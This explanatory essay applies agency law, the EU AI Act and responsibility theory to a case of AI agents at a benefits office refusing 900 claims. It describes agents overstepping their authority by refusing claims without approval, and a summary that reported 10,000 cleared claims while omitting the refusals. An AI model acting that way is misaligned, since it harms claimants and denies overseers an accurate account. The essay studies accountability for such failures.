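In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law, agents have actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated to them.

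Part of that authority is express, such as an instruction to pay a particular claim. The rest is implied and covers the smaller steps a job normally requires. A Lumen Learning textbook explains that without implied authority, no one could use an agent efficiently, because describing every duty would take too much effort.

Someone has apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that they have authority. Their acts can then bind the principal, even if the principal privately forbade those acts.

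An agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The appointing agent then answers to the principal for what the subagent does.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, so that it counts as authorised. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a conscious decision made with full knowledge of the relevant events. According to the California instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a principal can't accept only the benefits of a transaction.

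A company can ratify someone's conduct without signing anything. The law firm Proskauer describes a 2019 ruling about a loan company whose contractor had hired debt collectors. The company had no prior relationship with the collectors, but the court held that it could have ratified their conduct by accepting the payments they collected. The court then had to consider how much the company knew when it accepted the money.

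### What carries over to software

AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. Kleinberger (2011) states that a computer program can't be one, even when it serves as an intermediary. Unlike a human agent who exceeds their authority, a coordinating AI agent can't lose a job or pay compensation, so the rule that an appointing agent answers for its subagents doesn't help the director or the claimants.

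Ratification is also a poor fit. The American Law Institute reports a case about an unlawful text-message advertisement in which the court held that a company can't ratify the act of a supposed agent that wasn't actually its agent. A court might instead treat the office as having acted itself, with software as its tool. For example, Air Canada had to honour a price its customer-service chatbot had promised a passenger, although the airline hadn't wanted to offer it.

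Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite the Air Canada case and argue against applying agency law directly to software. They instead use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. For example, they treat the law's concern with unauthorised acts as a reason to restrict the interfaces a program can use to reach other systems, since a program doesn't respond to penalties as an employee does. They also point out that computer science has no counterpart to a human agent's duty of loyalty. That gap would matter to an office whose agents favour their developer's services.

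### The 900 refusals

Agency law is only an analogy here, because public offices also have to follow administrative law. It still separates several questions that people combine when they ask whether the director approved a choice.

The director gave no express authority to refuse incomplete claims. Whether the agents had implied authority depends on what a competent caseworker would have understood from the same instruction. If the office normally writes to claimants before refusing, a caseworker would have known to write first. The answer would be less clear if the director had also told everyone to clear the backlog by Friday, whatever it took.

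The claimants had every reason to believe refusals sent on the office's letterhead, so the office shouldn't be able to tell someone who missed a rent payment that the agents had acted on their own. It also shouldn't be able to plead ignorance. What a human agent knows about their work generally counts as the principal's knowledge in dealings with outsiders (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

The refusals might also be invalid. Under the American Law Institute's rules, if the law doesn't allow a person to delegate an act, the person hasn't legally done it when an agent does it for them. If only an official may refuse a claim, the 900 claims could still be open.

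The director didn't ratify the refusals by accepting the summary, because the summary didn't mention them. But a director who leaves the refusals in place after the auditor reports them has adopted them, and can't keep reporting 10,000 cleared claims while blaming the agents for how they did it.

### Current rules and proposals

Under the European Union's AI Act, software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits is high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, override it and stop it.

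Article 26 applies to the deployer, which here is the office. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, but Claude Code keeps transcripts for only 30 days by default. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee.

These duties don't apply yet. They will apply to systems like the benefits office's from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the oversight obligations haven't changed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Act's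 demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendment only postponed them.

The office could also take on the provider's duties. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that this happens when a deployer repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. An office might be repurposing a system in this way if it sets up a general-purpose agent to decide benefit claims.

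Australia's industry department published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* in August 2026. The Gradient Institute wrote the report, which doesn't commit the government to any policy. In it, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that every agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, its guardrails and the business process it carries out. They distinguish two ways of losing track of responsibility. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent caused an outcome, or they may find the agent but not the person or organisation behind it, perhaps because several people's agents used one shared account.

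Better records solve much of this, but they don't help when every step was reasonable by itself. For example, one agent might set incomplete claims aside, a second might close any claim left untouched for a week, and a third might record closed claims as refused. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability to named roles before the run, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards.

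The problem is harder when the agents come from different companies. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that liability rules assume a single AI system with a known developer and a person who authorised it. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't settle how to divide liability when one company's agent chooses another company's agent during the run. Product liability rules for components pose a similar difficulty because they assume that someone chose the parts in advance.

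She seems to overstate her case when she writes that an employer is liable for its employees' actions only if it authorised those specific actions. In the American Law Institute's version, the employer is liable if the employee was doing assigned work or acting under the employer's control. If courts treated AI agents similarly, the office would be liable for the refusals even though nobody there had authorised them.

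Anita Srinivasan proposes mandatory logging of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent, and explicit rules for dividing liability. The choice of rule could make a large difference to the claimants. Suppose they lost $600,000, a court finds three companies 50%, 30% and 20% at fault, and the second company is bankrupt:

| Rule | What the claimants recover |
| --- | --- |
| Joint and several liability | $600,000, all of it from either solvent company if they choose |
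| Proportional fault | $420,000, because the bankrupt company's share is lost |
| Presumption against the coordinating agent's developer | $600,000 from that developer, unless it can rebut the presumption |

### Blame without control

An inquiry might well examine only the director, whose name is on the approval, because no one is named on the handoff that led to the refusals.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, although an indicator light had misled them into thinking an open valve was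 closed.

Approving the work of AI agents can put a person in the same position. A director who has to approve 1,000 refusals in an afternoon can't check them properly, but each approval still looks like a decision. Reid and colleagues warn about reviewers who can approve but can't meaningfully intervene, and recommend giving them the power to pause the work, withdraw an agent's access and undo its actions.

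The obvious reply is that the office chose to use agents. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets principals act through others but doesn't let them escape the consequences of their choices. Without such a rule, an office could save money by delegating and leave the claimants to bear the losses from mistakes.

The reply is convincing, but it applies to the office more than to the director. The office chose the system, gets the savings and can pay compensation, while the director may have had no say in the purchase. The office can therefore be made liable to claimants without treating the director as personally at fault.

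### Giving one party the final say

The office might try to avoid the dispute by making exactly one party responsible for each decision. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) studied mathematically when this is possible. In their model, parties move one after another, each knowing all the earlier moves, until they reach an outcome. A party is responsible for the outcome if it could at some point have guaranteed a different one, whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if two or more parties are responsible. This definition concerns who had the power to prevent an outcome, whereas the experiments on teams of agents measured whether anyone used that power.

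Suppose the coordinating agent either pays a claim or proposes a refusal, and the director accepts or rejects each proposal. If the director rejects a refusal, the office pays. The model then gives these results:

| What happens | Could the agent have guaranteed the opposite? | Could the director? | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent pays | No, the director might have rejected a refusal | No, the agent never proposed one | Nobody |
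| The agent proposes a refusal and the director accepts | Yes, by paying | Yes, by rejecting it | Both |
| The agent proposes a refusal and the director rejects it | No | Yes, by accepting it | The director |

An ordinary approval step therefore leaves two parties responsible for a refusal and nobody responsible for a payment the agent makes by itself.

Naumov and Tao prove that any arrangement without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, it reaches a point where one party alone can choose any of the possible outcomes. With only two parties, one of them must have that power from the start. With three, the coordinating agent could send each claim to either the director or a deputy, who would decide it alone. The agent couldn't guarantee a payment or a refusal, so only the person who decided would be responsible.

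The converse of the theorem is false. In a simplified model of American lawmaking, Congress can reject a bill or pass it over the president's veto, so it can always decide the outcome. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both are responsible, because either could have made it law. So the director must have the final say, and the agents must also lose the power to settle a claim themselves.

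In the benefits office, the agents would gather the evidence and the director would decide whether to pay each claim. At two minutes a claim, that would take 333 hours. It would also remove a safeguard, because when a refusal needs both an agent and a person to agree, either one can stop a mistaken refusal. Keeping that safeguard may be worth some diffusion of responsibility.

The companion paper *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes a dean who can decide a question or leave it to a vote by a committee of three. No committee member can guarantee the result alone, but the dean could have, so the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides. A director who could have decided the claims but gave them to agents is in much the same position.

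The paper also considers someone who draws a straw without knowing which is short. Another straw would have given a different result, but it seems wrong to blame the person for not picking it. Naumov and Tao therefore add that, when information is incomplete, a responsible party must also have known how to prevent the outcome. This requirement helps a director who approved a batch of refusals without any way to see the reasons, but not one who had the reasons and didn't read them.

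### Who could have prevented it

The same test, applied more loosely, helps to compare the three parties who might answer for the 900 refusals:

| Party | What it could have done | What it couldn't easily do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The approver (the director) | Define "cleared", reserve refusals, ask how many claims ended in refusal | Read every handoff, or change the budget and the software |
| The deploying organisation (the office) | Block the refusal tool, test the agents on old claims, provide enough reviewers | Change how the model behaves by default |
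| The developer | Make agents ask before refusing, and list refusals separately in the summary | Know the office's rules on missing documents |

The director seems to have had the easiest remedy, because one sentence reserving refusals would have been enough if the software had enforced it. That is partly hindsight, though, because before the run the director had to guess which of many possible sentences would matter. The office could have blocked the refusal tool without predicting why an agent might use it.

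The developer knows less about each office, but a single better default would apply to every office that uses the product. If developers had to pay for every such mistake, though, offices would have little reason to write careful approvals.

The office should therefore answer to the claimants first. It had the most ways to prevent the refusals, and it can reopen the claims and pay what it owes without waiting for the others to agree on who was at fault. It can try to recover part of the cost from the developer, for example if the product was supposed to block refusals and didn't. The director should answer to the office for what a careful person in the job would have foreseen, and for anything the director knew about and didn't correct. If the director had asked for a second reviewer and the office had refused, whoever made that decision would bear more of the fault.
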